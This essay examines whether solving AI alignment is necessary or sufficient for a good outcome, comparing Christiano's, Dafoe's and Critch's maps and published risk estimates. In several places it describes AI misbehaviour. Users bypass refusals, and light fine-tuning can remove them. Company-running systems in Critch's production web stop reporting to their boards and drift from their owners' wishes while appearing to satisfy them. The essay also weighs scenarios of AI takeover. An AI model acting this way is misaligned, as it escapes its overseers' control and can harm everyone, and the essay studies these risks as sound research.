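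Developers already aim for something wider than the user's wishes. They train assistants to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, so a chemistry student can get help with a titration but not with a nerve agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this will hold. Users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals, and a little further training can remove the refusals altogether. Developers can also choose a different target, since much the same method that teaches a model to refuse to help with a coup could teach it to help. "Constitutional AI", which introduced a method where a model's training feedback comes from another model applying written principles, acknowledged that the method would also make harmful systems easier to train.

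So the same progress can lower the risk of an AI takeover and raise the risk that a would-be dictator uses AI to seize power. He gains most from a system that keeps following him as his wishes change, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment, and little from one that might start pursuing its own aims partway through his plan. A system that shares his goals at first but doesn't notice when he changes the plan is also much less useful to him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope for forms of alignment that are good enough to prevent a takeover without being this useful to tyrants. They also warn that partial alignment could do little to prevent a takeover but still let someone do catastrophic damage once.

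The premise about harmful wishes doesn't require malicious intent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, alongside deliberate harm. The report it introduces, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes scenarios of totalitarianism, war and decay, in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without taking it over.

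Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that harm can come from requests that are each acceptable. In his example, an assistant helps a small hacking group with unfamiliar software by explaining how it is organised, interpreting logs and adapting code. Each answer might be fine by itself, but together they can let the group carry out an attack it would otherwise have abandoned. He also worries about institutions that depend on actions being slow and expensive. If a planning office can read 40 objections to a new bridge, and assistants help residents send 40,000, the office stops working even though every assistant did what its user asked.

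Großmann claims more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts needn't make an aligned whole. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. The result is suggestive, but Großmann says that none of the studies he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They show that training individual agents well doesn't automatically produce good groups, but leave open what perfectly aligned agents would do together.

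Anyone who fears an AI takeover should find the premise about power easy to accept. If an AI system could conquer the world for its own purposes, a person who controlled it could presumably use it to do the same. Someone who doubts that any AI could be that powerful can reject both dangers, but a weaker system might still help somebody start a war or make a disease.

The remaining premise, that nothing else will stop the harm, is the most open to dispute. Courts, police forces and voters already stop many people from doing what they want. If many people have aligned systems, an aspiring dictator would also have to defeat those systems. But one group might get a powerful system well before the others, and a government might control both the systems and the police. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend better protection against manipulated prompts, technical controls on AI systems and, above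 all, good governance.

### Help from aligned systems

The best reason to think solving alignment might be enough is that aligned systems could help with the other problems. A government with an adviser far more capable than any human could ask it how to verify a treaty, detect an engineered virus or avoid an unintended war. People would then only have to solve alignment themselves. This would also explain why someone might put alignment first while agreeing that the other problems are just as serious.

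Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this, but replies that aligned superintelligence could solve only some of the challenges, because others will arrive too early for it to help. If a biology model can help someone design a dangerous virus two years before any system can organise a worldwide defence, people have to get through those two years mostly on their own.

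Other solutions, such as agreements to share power, have to be in place beforehand. Suppose two countries' economies follow the same path of accelerating growth, with sizes of 1, 2, 8 and then 64 in successive years, but one country is a year ahead. At first the leader's economy is twice as large as the other's. A year later it is four times as large, and the year after that eight times. As with the windfall clause, a promise to share the gains is easiest to make before anyone knows who will be ahead. Once the lead is obvious, the leader might not want a fair agreement, even if a brilliant adviser could draft one.

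Advice also only helps people who want the right thing. An aligned system would advise a dictator on staying in power as readily as it would advise a parliament on limiting him. Christiano said the danger that scared him most was people's values drifting towards something they would once have rejected. If that has already happened, people may not ask for advice at all.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. If aligned systems arrive before the worst dangers and reach many responsible people, they could make the remaining problems much easier. So the order in which abilities appear and who gets them matter as much as alignment. Dafoe raised both questions in his agenda.

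### Whether alignment is necessary

Being aligned is a property of an AI system, and alignment research is work that tries to produce that property. Either could turn out to be unnecessary while the other is still needed.

Alignment would be unnecessary if people never built AI powerful enough to be dangerous, or if misaligned systems could not defeat humanity. People might also survive under a misaligned system far stronger than they are. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that an advanced superintelligence is likely to be misaligned and that people have little chance of protecting themselves against it, but argues that these facts "are not enough to guarantee catastrophe." It first considers a world in which people can credibly threaten the system with sanctions, then one in which they cannot but rival systems compete for what people produce, then one without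 rivals. In the bleakest case, the system has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

A farmer who expects to depend on a herd for 20 years has a long-term stake in it, and so a reason to feed it, while one who is leaving next week may sell every animal. But even the farmer who stays controls the herd. People who survived because they were useful to a powerful system would similarly avoid extinction but still be ruled by it.

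The research programme would be unnecessary if alignment turned out to be easy. Christiano has said companies might solve the problem simply by trying to make good products, perhaps with some pressure from worried employees. He thought it quite unclear how hard alignment is, and was sceptical of confidence in either direction.

A blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes guesses that show the difference between the property and the programme. The book argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer listed five things that could prevent this and guessed how likely each was to work if the ones above it had failed.

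| What could prevent disaster | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Current training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment | 70% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% |
| A failed attempt at serious harm leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| Even a superintelligent AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

All five have to fail, so the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Only two of the five make the AI aligned. On these figures, there is about an 8% chance that people build misaligned superintelligent agents, but they would still avoid disaster in roughly two thirds of those cases, so alignment isn't strictly necessary.

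The research programme is still very valuable on the same figures. If there were no chance of researchers finding better methods, and everything else stayed the same, the risk would rise from 2.6% to 8.6%. Someone who believes that alignment will probably come by default, and that humanity might survive without it, could therefore still have good reason to fund the research.

### Dafoe's claim about institutions

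Dafoe made a stronger claim than any of these. He called the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with his four sources of catastrophe. He thought they would let people radically reduce, and plausibly eliminate, the risks, and that without such institutions it might take "a technical miracle" to get through the transition safely.

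Three of his four dangers (totalitarianism, great-power war and value erosion from competition) come from how people treat each other, so institutions could plausibly act on them directly. Misalignment is different because no law can give a system the right goals. Institutions can only fund alignment research, give researchers time and stop careless developers from skipping the work.

If alignment turns out to be impossible, the right institutions would have to prevent anyone from building dangerous systems at all. Dafoe's claim that the right institutions are sufficient therefore holds only if they include something like the off switch that Barnett and Scher want.

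Dafoe's claim about institutions is compatible with alignment being necessary for the safe use of powerful AI, so accepting it doesn't require valuing technical research any less. A good health service might be sufficient to rid a country of measles even though the vaccine is necessary, because the service would make sure people were vaccinated. Similarly, good institutions might be sufficient because they would lead people to do the alignment work.

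The argument that good institutions are necessary has a gap, which Dafoe partly admits in his remark about a miracle. If alignment proved very easy, the world might avoid misaligned AI even with poor institutions. But that miracle wouldn't stop a dictator from using aligned AI against his opponents. A technical substitute for institutions would have to deal with all four dangers, perhaps with systems that refuse to help tyrants and that nobody can retrain. Someone would then have to decide what counts as tyranny, and people create institutions to answer that sort of question.

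The word "right" is a more serious problem. If the right institutions are whichever ones would make AI go well, they are sufficient by definition, so the claim is uninformative. To test it, someone has to describe the institutions separately and then ask whether they would work. Dafoe described several, from a body that writes safety standards to one with a monopoly on dangerous technology. He thought the standards body was feasible, but it seems unlikely to be sufficient by itself. He doubted that the great powers would accept the bodies that come closer to being sufficient.

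The claim doesn't rank institutions above alignment research either. Even if both are necessary, we can't infer from that which is harder, which is more neglected or where another year of work would do more good.

### Christiano's percentages

Christiano told Filan in the 2021 interview that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that people succeed. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if they failed as badly as possible. For example, a 15% chance of losing nearly everything would give an expected loss of about 15%.

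He also called this a minority of the potential he expected humanity to lose. If misalignment accounts for 15 points and that is less than half, the expected loss from all causes must be more than 30 points. He added that humanity can't take many 20% hits before nothing is left; three in a row would leave about half.

In April 2023, he published a more detailed set of guesses. Most of them concern the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future by then, made up as follows:

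| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build later do | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| People mess up in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Of the 46% chance of an irreversibly bad future, AI takeover accounts for 22 points and everything else for 24. If we simply subtract the takeover risk, perfect alignment would cut the total to 24%, slightly more than half of the original risk.

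How much solved alignment would help depends on whether the goal is to prevent takeover or mass death. Christiano put the chance that most people die within those ten years at 20%, of which 11 points came from takeover. Perfect alignment would remove all of the takeover risk and reduce the chance of mass death to 9%.

The 7 points for later takeovers are hard to classify. Under his 2018 definition, an aligned system that builds an unaligned one by mistake has made a failure of competence, not alignment. If "perfect alignment" covers only the systems that people build themselves, it removes 15 points and leaves 31. It removes all 22 only if each generation of systems passes alignment on to the next.

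The subtraction is also rough because a world that avoids takeover can still go wrong in other ways. Other causes do damage in 24 of the 78 cases without takeover, or about 31%. If the 22 takeover cases faced the same odds once takeover was prevented, about 7 of them would go wrong some other way. Solving alignment would then cut the total from 46% to about 31%, a drop of 15 points instead of the 22 that simple subtraction gives.

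Even that assumes the cases where alignment prevents a takeover are typical. Takeover may be most likely in worlds where companies race and governments don't cooperate, and those worlds are also more prone to war. In that case, more of the saved cases would go wrong. Aligned systems might also make the other disasters less likely by helping people cooperate, or more likely by helping tyrants. The figures also don't measure how good or bad each outcome would be. Christiano wrote that a takeover may not even be an objectively terrible future, though he thinks it is pretty bad in expectation.

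His figures also take into account the effort he expects people to make. In the comments, he guessed that the chance of takeover by systems people build might be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% as things are. By that guess, the expected efforts lower the risk by 35 percentage points. Those efforts include policy as well as research, so alignment research accounts for only part of the reduction. But judging the research by the remaining 15% alone would badly underestimate its value.

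Christiano thought "no effort" was seriously ambiguous, since it's hard to separate voluntary precautions from regulation. If people never made any effort, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at 80–90%, assuming nothing else went wrong first.

He also warned readers not to rely on these estimates. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to that one either. He said his answer to the same question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

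One way to take that literally is to round every figure to the nearest of 10%, 30% and 100%, which are about equally far apart in proportion. Takeover (22%), the other causes (24%) and the total (46%) all become 30%. The rounded figures no longer add up, and they can't show whether takeover is a larger danger than the other causes, but they still put both well above zero.

### Later guesses

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a May 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, later split the risk by cause. It estimated that if people develop AI that matches human abilities by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5.7% from loss of control over AI and 6.0% from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics that AI makes worse.

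These figures combine several guesses. The contestants started with public forecasts of a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible for one, which multiply to about 17%. They divided this by a 65% chance that such AI would exist by 2070, which gives about 26%. Finally, they estimated that 22% of these catastrophes would be permanent and due to loss of control, and that 23% would be permanent with other causes. So the near-tie depends mostly on their own judgement in the last step. They warned that they had used single numbers instead of ranges, and had not had time to test their main claims rigorously.

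The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared the 2.6% risk from misaligned AI with a chance of about 8% that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

| Estimate | Misalignment or loss of control | Other causes | Share from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 52% |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 2023 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 51% |
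| Reviewer of the 2025 book | 2.6% | 8% | 75% |

The shares look more alike than the underlying numbers, which differ by a factor of more than eight for misalignment. But the rows don't measure the same thing. Christiano includes dystopias and unwise commitments, the contest entry assumes that advanced AI arrives, and the reviewer counts only extinction and disempowerment. The reviewer also thought most of the value at stake would be lost in futures that were merely much worse than they could have been, which the table leaves out. The three estimates also aren't independent, because people in this field read and quote one another.

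In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The survey didn't divide that risk by cause. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards doing less work on misaligned AI than at present.

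They were answering a question about where additional effort should go, so someone could rate misalignment as the greatest risk and still think it already gets more than its share of effort. One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen people with broadly similar views, and that prominent memos on the reading list had argued for more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and said it was the main reason he expected mass deaths in the coming decade.

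Nobody can check these numbers against a record of past cases. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Several reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI gave estimates that differed by a factor of about a million, although they all used the same framework. One person who replied to Christiano's post with his own figures assigned 33% to outcomes that didn't fit any of his categories.

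Changing two of the guesses can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the book's reviewer is too optimistic about two of the five ways out. If the chance that current training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment is 20% instead of 70%, and the chance that a failed attempt at harm leads to a shutdown is 10% instead of 60%, the risk from misaligned AI rises from 2.6% to about 16%, twice the reviewer's figure for everything else. A funder who had moved money away from alignment because other causes made up 75% of the total risk would have a reason to move it back.

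## Whether alignment can be separated from the rest of the work

Someone who puts their money or career into one branch of a map assumes that people can make progress on it without waiting for the others. Many alignment researchers agree that alignment won't be enough to make AI go well, yet they spend nearly all their working time on it. Rohin Shah explained why in December 2020, in comments on another researcher's redrawing of Christiano's tree.

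### Shah's case for specialising

Shah thinks that aligning one AI system with one person is an unusually clear-cut technical problem. Researchers train a system in some environment and want to make sure it isn't trying to hurt them. They can start on this before very powerful AI exists. The definition of alignment is imprecise, so the problem is clear-cut only by comparison, but it's still much easier to design an experiment about alignment than about how to "cope with the impacts of AI".

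Alignment researchers also don't have to predict what governments will do or how public attitudes will change, so Shah considers their problem more timeless. Someone who drafted an AI agreement between the United States and China in 2017 might have had to rewrite it after the trade war began the following year. A method for finding hidden goals in a neural network would have worked just as well afterwards. It could still go out of date if developers stopped using neural networks, so alignment research depends on forecasts too. But those forecasts are about technology, which technical researchers are better placed to predict.

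Progress on the one-person problem should also help when many people are involved. Shah's example is fairness. Suppose a city wants an AI system to share out school places fairly. With poor alignment methods, the system may learn to offer every district the same number of places, because that is easy to measure, and send siblings to schools on opposite sides of the city. Better methods would let the city train a system that aims for what people mean by fairness.

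Some problems would remain even with well-aligned systems, such as two countries using them to fight each other. Shah thinks governments, courts, the police and antitrust authorities are better suited to handling these problems than technical researchers are. In a survey talk on alignment research, Shah named conflict and the locking in of poor values as ways AI could cause a disaster that no system intended, and then moved on to the technical problems.

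He also thinks he is far better at technical work than at anything else he could do about AI, and he supports the people who work on governance. A surgeon who wants fewer road deaths may save more lives by operating than by campaigning for speed cameras, as long as others campaign.

The argument is weakest where it relies on somebody else. Shah expected the researcher Andrew Critch to disagree most with the claim about institutions, though he wasn't entirely sure why.

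### One person or many, one system or many

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done give one or more systems responsibility for it. The paper classifies delegation by the number of people and the number of systems, always listing the number of people first.

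| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | Single/single: a woman asks an assistant to book her train | Single/multi: a shop uses one system to order stock and another to set prices |
| **Several people or institutions** | Multi/single: a city's residents share a system that controls the traffic lights | Multi/multi: rival airlines each use their own system to set fares |

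An institution can count as one person if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger say it's an open question when institutions meet this condition.

They define alignment broadly enough to include a system that serves all of humanity, but observe that most technical safety research had dealt with one person and one system. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) used the word more narrowly, to mean getting a system to do, or try to do, what one person or institution wants. In that sense, all of Christiano's alignment branch fits in the table's single/single box. About half of Critch's reason for writing the post was his worry that progress in that box would not be enough to prevent human extinction.

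One reason for the worry is that the single/single case is hard to maintain. Suppose two friends build a system that runs factories better than any manager. Investors and governments will want a say in how the friends use it. The friends may fall out, because they never discussed what to do if it worked. They can earn a fortune by selling copies, and rivals who see it working will build their own. Soon hundreds of owners could be using hundreds of systems that nobody designed to work together. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis.

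They see value in single/single research, which accounts for 12 of the 29 research directions they describe. But they want researchers to start on the harder cases before the world needs the answers.

### Five companies and an aquifer

Individually aligned systems can still do great damage together. For example, five companies might bottle water from the same aquifer, a layer of water-holding rock underground. The aquifer has a reserve of 900 million litres, and rain adds 100 million litres a year. If the reserve runs out, seawater gets in and ruins the aquifer for good.

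Each company makes $1 a litre and can pump either 20 million or 50 million litres a year. If they all pump 20 million, the total matches the rain. Each company has an AI system that is perfectly aligned with its owners. The owners ask it how to make the most money over the next 30 years, and it answers honestly. The table shows one company's income over those 30 years.

| | This company pumps 20 million litres | This company pumps 50 million litres |
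|---|---|---|
| **The other four pump 20 million each** | $600 million | $1,500 million |
| **The other four pump 50 million each** | $150 million | $300 million |

Each company earns more by pumping 50 million litres, whatever the others do, so all five systems recommend it. Each system also warns its owners that the water will run out in six years. The owners go ahead anyway, because if the other companies keep pumping, the water will run out within eight years even if their own company holds back. Each company makes $300 million instead of the $600 million it would have made had all five held back, and the local people lose their water.

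Each system already does what its owners want, given what the other companies are doing. None of them lied, disobeyed or misunderstood, so making them more faithful to their owners wouldn't help.

Companies can already ruin an aquifer without AI, but AI could make this kind of damage faster and more widespread. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that half of humanity suddenly became able to think a thousand times faster. Such a person could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but industries could also pollute the world before anyone worked out how to stop them. Critch and Krueger suggest that powerful AI systems, each aligned with its own user, could have a similar effect if they spread quickly.

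The example also makes Shah's reliance on courts and antitrust authorities look less safe. None of the five companies broke a rule, and Critch points out that harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible for it. Antitrust authorities might even make matters worse by treating an agreement among the companies to sell less water as a cartel.

A government could still limit how much each company pumps. Critch and Krueger give the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an encouraging precedent. Countries signed it 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That is quick for a treaty, but at that pace the aquifer would have been ruined for eight years by the time a limit was signed. Their discouraging precedent is the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but hadn't worked out how to fight a war that included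 them. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but argue that it's wise to prepare for the worse one.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a much larger story of this kind. Companies buy software that automates their managers, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow, and form what Critch calls a production web. Goods become very cheap, so it's hard to persuade a court that anyone is being harmed. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

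Critch argues that aligning or shutting down one company wouldn't prevent this, because competition would push another into its place. He thinks people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Several critics, including Christiano, replied that the systems in this story must be misaligned with their own owners. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, so an aligned system running a company would tell its board what was happening. Critch answered that the meetings slowed the companies down, so each board had told its system to stop checking in, while wishing that the other boards wouldn't do the same. Christiano still considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

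The aquifer example avoids this objection because the owners know exactly what their systems are doing. But they stand to lose only a business, and they would have a much stronger reason to stop if the systems warned them that pumping would kill everyone, including them. One critic of the production web argued that honest AI advisers would give that warning to the leaders of the few countries able to control the companies, and that those leaders would act on it, much as they have avoided nuclear war.

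The case for a separate multi-party problem is therefore strongest for damage that hurts everyone but doesn't obviously threaten the people giving the orders. Slow damage could also fit this description when no single step looks fatal, even if it ends in extinction.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

In his 2020 post, Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much they would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad, and he called the scores entirely subjective. He gave 1 to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want and is a large part of alignment research. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can turn many people's wishes into a group decision, and 8 to research that makes AI systems easier to understand.

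Critch expected companies that learned to align powerful systems to come under pressure to sell them. As the systems spread, society would become too complicated and fast for people to follow, and they would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought neither the law nor the research was ready for this. He also thought it would be a terrible idea to leave the problem to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied it themselves couldn't tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

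In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI. But he thought a solution to the one-person case would already suggest ways to handle the other cases. A company or government could use the same methods to get systems that work for the whole organisation, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies, as people do now.

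In the aquifer example, this would mean that the five companies' systems negotiate a pumping limit in an afternoon, while the local council's system helps it write and enforce a rule. No new kind of technical research seems necessary. Christiano asked which risks Critch thought technical research on groups could reduce. Christiano called improving institutions one of the most important things people could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted AI to get better at tasks that help society make good decisions.

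Critch replied that strengthening every individual doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and might bring disaster closer. He wanted AI systems to fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair. For example, a company has little reason to accept a pumping limit if it can't check that its rivals' systems will stay within it. Research that lets rivals inspect each other's systems could make such an agreement possible.

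Christiano and Critch both think that alignment isn't enough and that relations between many people and many systems matter. They disagree about how much danger would remain if every system were aligned with its user, and about how much of that danger technical research could remove. Christiano thought that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. In 2021, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through rival cultures gradually giving up control of their technology at 10% or more. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at no more than about 3%.

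Part of this disagreement is about labels. If companies compete to release systems that slowly stop serving their owners, Critch can blame the competition and Christiano can blame the misalignment, so they could put the story on different branches even if they agreed on every event in it.

They also disagree about where another researcher would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to try hard to make systems that do what their users want, because users pay for that. He therefore wanted new researchers to work on something companies would neglect. Shah also thinks the commercial incentives are strong, and has put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at about 10% if nobody makes a special effort to protect the long-term future. But he is much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance will handle the other problems.

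The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy suggested that to settle the question, people would need to know how quickly each kind of research will progress anyway, how hard each is, and whether one has to wait for the other. They would also need to know how bad the future would be if AI systems served only a small, powerful group. If that future would be almost as bad as one run by misaligned AI, the case for working on alignment alone gets weaker.

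### Experiments with groups of agents

Companies now use teams of AI agents, so researchers can study some of these questions directly. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* summarises work by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the ways such teams fail into problems of specification, coordination and checking the finished task. Only coordination problems clearly require more than one agent. A single agent can also work from a bad description of its task or fail to check the result, so some team failures may be ordinary failures of individual systems.

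Other failures appear only when one compares several agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that similar agents can all make the same mistake, and that this looks just like agreement. Suppose three agents check a bank's payments, and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one fraud in 8,000, but if they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in 20.

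Juries and markets work partly because the people in them make different mistakes. If most citizens took advice from the same model, they could all make the same mistake, even if the model was honestly trying to help each of them. This is a problem for Christiano's hope that aligned systems will simply join existing institutions. Using a greater variety of models might reduce the problem, and that depends more on buyers or regulators who care about variety than on a new theory of delegation.

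Shen and colleagues found that groups of agents scored worse on ethics than single agents, which gives Critch some further support. But all this evidence is mainly about teams that work together on a task, which is single/multi delegation. Critch is most worried about systems that belong to rivals, and results from cooperating agents can't show whether five competing companies would agree to save an aquifer.

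### Whose wishes count

In practice, someone who works only on alignment has to take some answers from the other branches, such as who the operator is and what the operator wants.

Suppose a town council asks an AI system to build whatever the council wants on an empty plot, but the council's three members rank the options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
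| Ana | Library | Park | Pool |
| Ben | Park | Pool | Library |
| Carla | Pool | Library | Park |

Two of the three council members prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library. The council as a whole has no preferred option until somebody chooses a voting rule. If the members first vote between the library and the park, and the winner then faces the pool, they will build the pool. If they start with the park and the pool, they will build the library.

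An alignment researcher can teach the system to follow the council's rule, but knowing how to train AI systems doesn't help her judge which rule is right. Christiano's reply to Critch applies here, because real councils already have rules that a system can work within. Alignment can be separated from the rest of the work as long as somebody has already settled who decides and how.

The separation breaks down when nobody has decided what a system should aim for, as with one that is supposed to serve all of humanity. Shah's talk mentions one proposal, in which a system combines the preferences of everyone affected and everyone agrees not to fight the result. Kosoy thinks this would need good theories of how to combine preferences and a design that is easy to use and hard to hack. If only a few very powerful systems existed, anyone who took over the channel people used to tell the systems their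 wishes would have enormous power. Christiano thought this kind of direct democracy was an unlikely way to reach a good future, and probably undesirable as a replacement for the state.

Even an accepted rule may not be enough if the system can change the wishes the rule takes into account. For example, an adviser that persuades Ben to prefer the library has decided the council's vote without breaking any rule.

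### Laws that depend on research

The branches also meet in policy work, which Shah noticed in two parts of Christiano's tree. Critch thinks technical researchers can do most for humanity's survival by preparing for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on AI companies. For example, if voters want a law that stops chatbots from passing themselves off as human, companies can say it is impossible to obey when the necessary methods are ten years away. That excuse is much less convincing if researchers have already published methods that work.

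Shah agreed that this was valuable but thought it was a reason to do alignment research. Most such demands ask companies to give their systems a vaguely described property, such as fairness or honesty. Alignment researchers study how to train a system to have such a property and keep it in new situations. Shah expected that within a decade their methods would ensure that language systems almost never deceived people into thinking they were human.

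One project could therefore reduce the alignment tax, make a law practical, and protect society from a technology's effects. Dafoe's split between safety and governance fits such a project better than the tree does, because one person can run the experiments while another drafts the law. But they have to talk to each other, or the researcher may spend years on a property that no law will require.

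Some laws don't have to wait for research. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that such companies must document every step of development, and that a regulator can block a product if the process isn't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any new technology. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Christiano for AXRP, added that some demands shouldn't be met, such as demands for rules that large companies have shaped to keep out smaller rivals. Alignment researchers can leave much of this work to others, but a researcher who follows Critch's advice has to judge which demands are good.

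### Research and release dates

Critch's most serious objection to specialising in alignment is that alignment research could make the other branches harder. He argues that companies will use better alignment methods to release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties.

Critch assumes that a company releases a system as soon as it is reliable enough. Better methods would then bring the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, better methods would also make the released systems more reliable.

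Suppose a company scores its new system for reliability and speed. Both scores start at 60 and would rise by 1 point a month, but alignment research makes reliability rise by 3 points a month.

| The company releases the system when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 72 | Month 12, reliability 72 | Month 4, reliability 72 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 144 | Month 12, reliability 72 | Month 6, reliability 78 |

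Under Critch's rule, the world loses eight months of preparation because of the research, and the system is no safer. Under Christiano's rule, the world loses six months, but the system is safer. Because the release comes earlier either way, Christiano's model still includes the lost preparation time that worries Critch, but it adds a safety benefit to weigh against that loss.

The value of that benefit depends on what the company would otherwise have released. Another commenter, Nisan, expected companies to release badly aligned systems anyway, in which case better methods could prevent a disaster. Nisan also thought good methods would make it easier to demand that companies use them, so alignment research could both give governments an argument and leave them less time.

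OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra fits Critch's rule fairly well, though it is only one case from one company. Better alignment methods might well have led to an earlier release, and the replacement did about as well on most alignment tests as the last released model, as if the company had aimed for a fixed standard.

Critch later agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment is good. He and Christiano never agreed on how much alignment research changes the date. Critch doubted they could settle this publicly, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies plan.

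## What later writers kept and dropped from the maps

A researcher can reasonably spend her whole career on alignment as long as other people work on the other branches. Those people need to know the branches exist, and many of them will learn about the field from a summary rather than from Christiano's tree, Dafoe's agenda or Karnofsky's essays.

A summary can be accurate and still mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he needs an operation, a course of tablets and six months of exercises, and the patient's brother tells the family only that the operation is on Tuesday. The family may never find out that the patient needs help with the exercises. People who check citations in medical journals usually look for claims that the cited source doesn't support, and the brother's statement would pass that check. With a map, it's more useful to ask whether a later writer's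 point needed the missing branches, and whether readers could tell that they existed.

### Seven works that used the maps

Nobody seems to have published a study of how writers cite the three maps. Seven works from 2019 to 2022 that are easy to find online give a first impression. Four were posted on internet forums used by alignment researchers and effective altruists, and three are research papers. One work draws on two maps, so the table has eight entries.

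| How the work used the map | Christiano | Dafoe | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept every branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Named the other branches and set them aside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Used one part, for a point that needed only that part | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Presented one branch as nearly the whole job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed the map in its bibliography, purpose unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these entries are weaker than others. Two in Christiano's column cite his 2018 definition of alignment, which is older than the tree. Both of Karnofsky's entries borrow a term from him without discussing his essays. Dafoe's only entry is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a technical paper that lists his agenda in its bibliography, but the listing doesn't show which part of that long agenda the paper used.

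One of the five works that used Christiano's ideas treats alignment as nearly the whole job, but five works are far too few to give a rate. Even in a random sample, one in five wouldn't be very surprising whether the true share were 2% or 60%. This sample also wasn't random. Most of the writers were already interested in alignment, and the sample has no books, no government reports and nothing from 2025 or 2026. It can show that writers have done each of these things, but not how often.

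### The whole tree, and a tree with new boxes

Christiano posted his tree on 13 October 2019, and Shah sent the whole tree to his newsletter's subscribers about five weeks later. Shah commented on all three main branches but kept his opinions separate from the tree.

In the rest of that issue, Shah and his co-writers summarised four works under technical alignment. Under strategy and policy, they only linked to one post, about policy careers in the European Union, without summarising it. That's a fair balance for a newsletter about alignment, but if other issues were similar, subscribers would have read about the alignment branch every week after seeing the whole map only once.

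In late 2020, another alignment researcher published a redrawn version of Christiano's tree beside the original and called the two only marginally different. The new tree kept "make AI go well" at the top and all three branches below it, but most of the accompanying post was about alignment.

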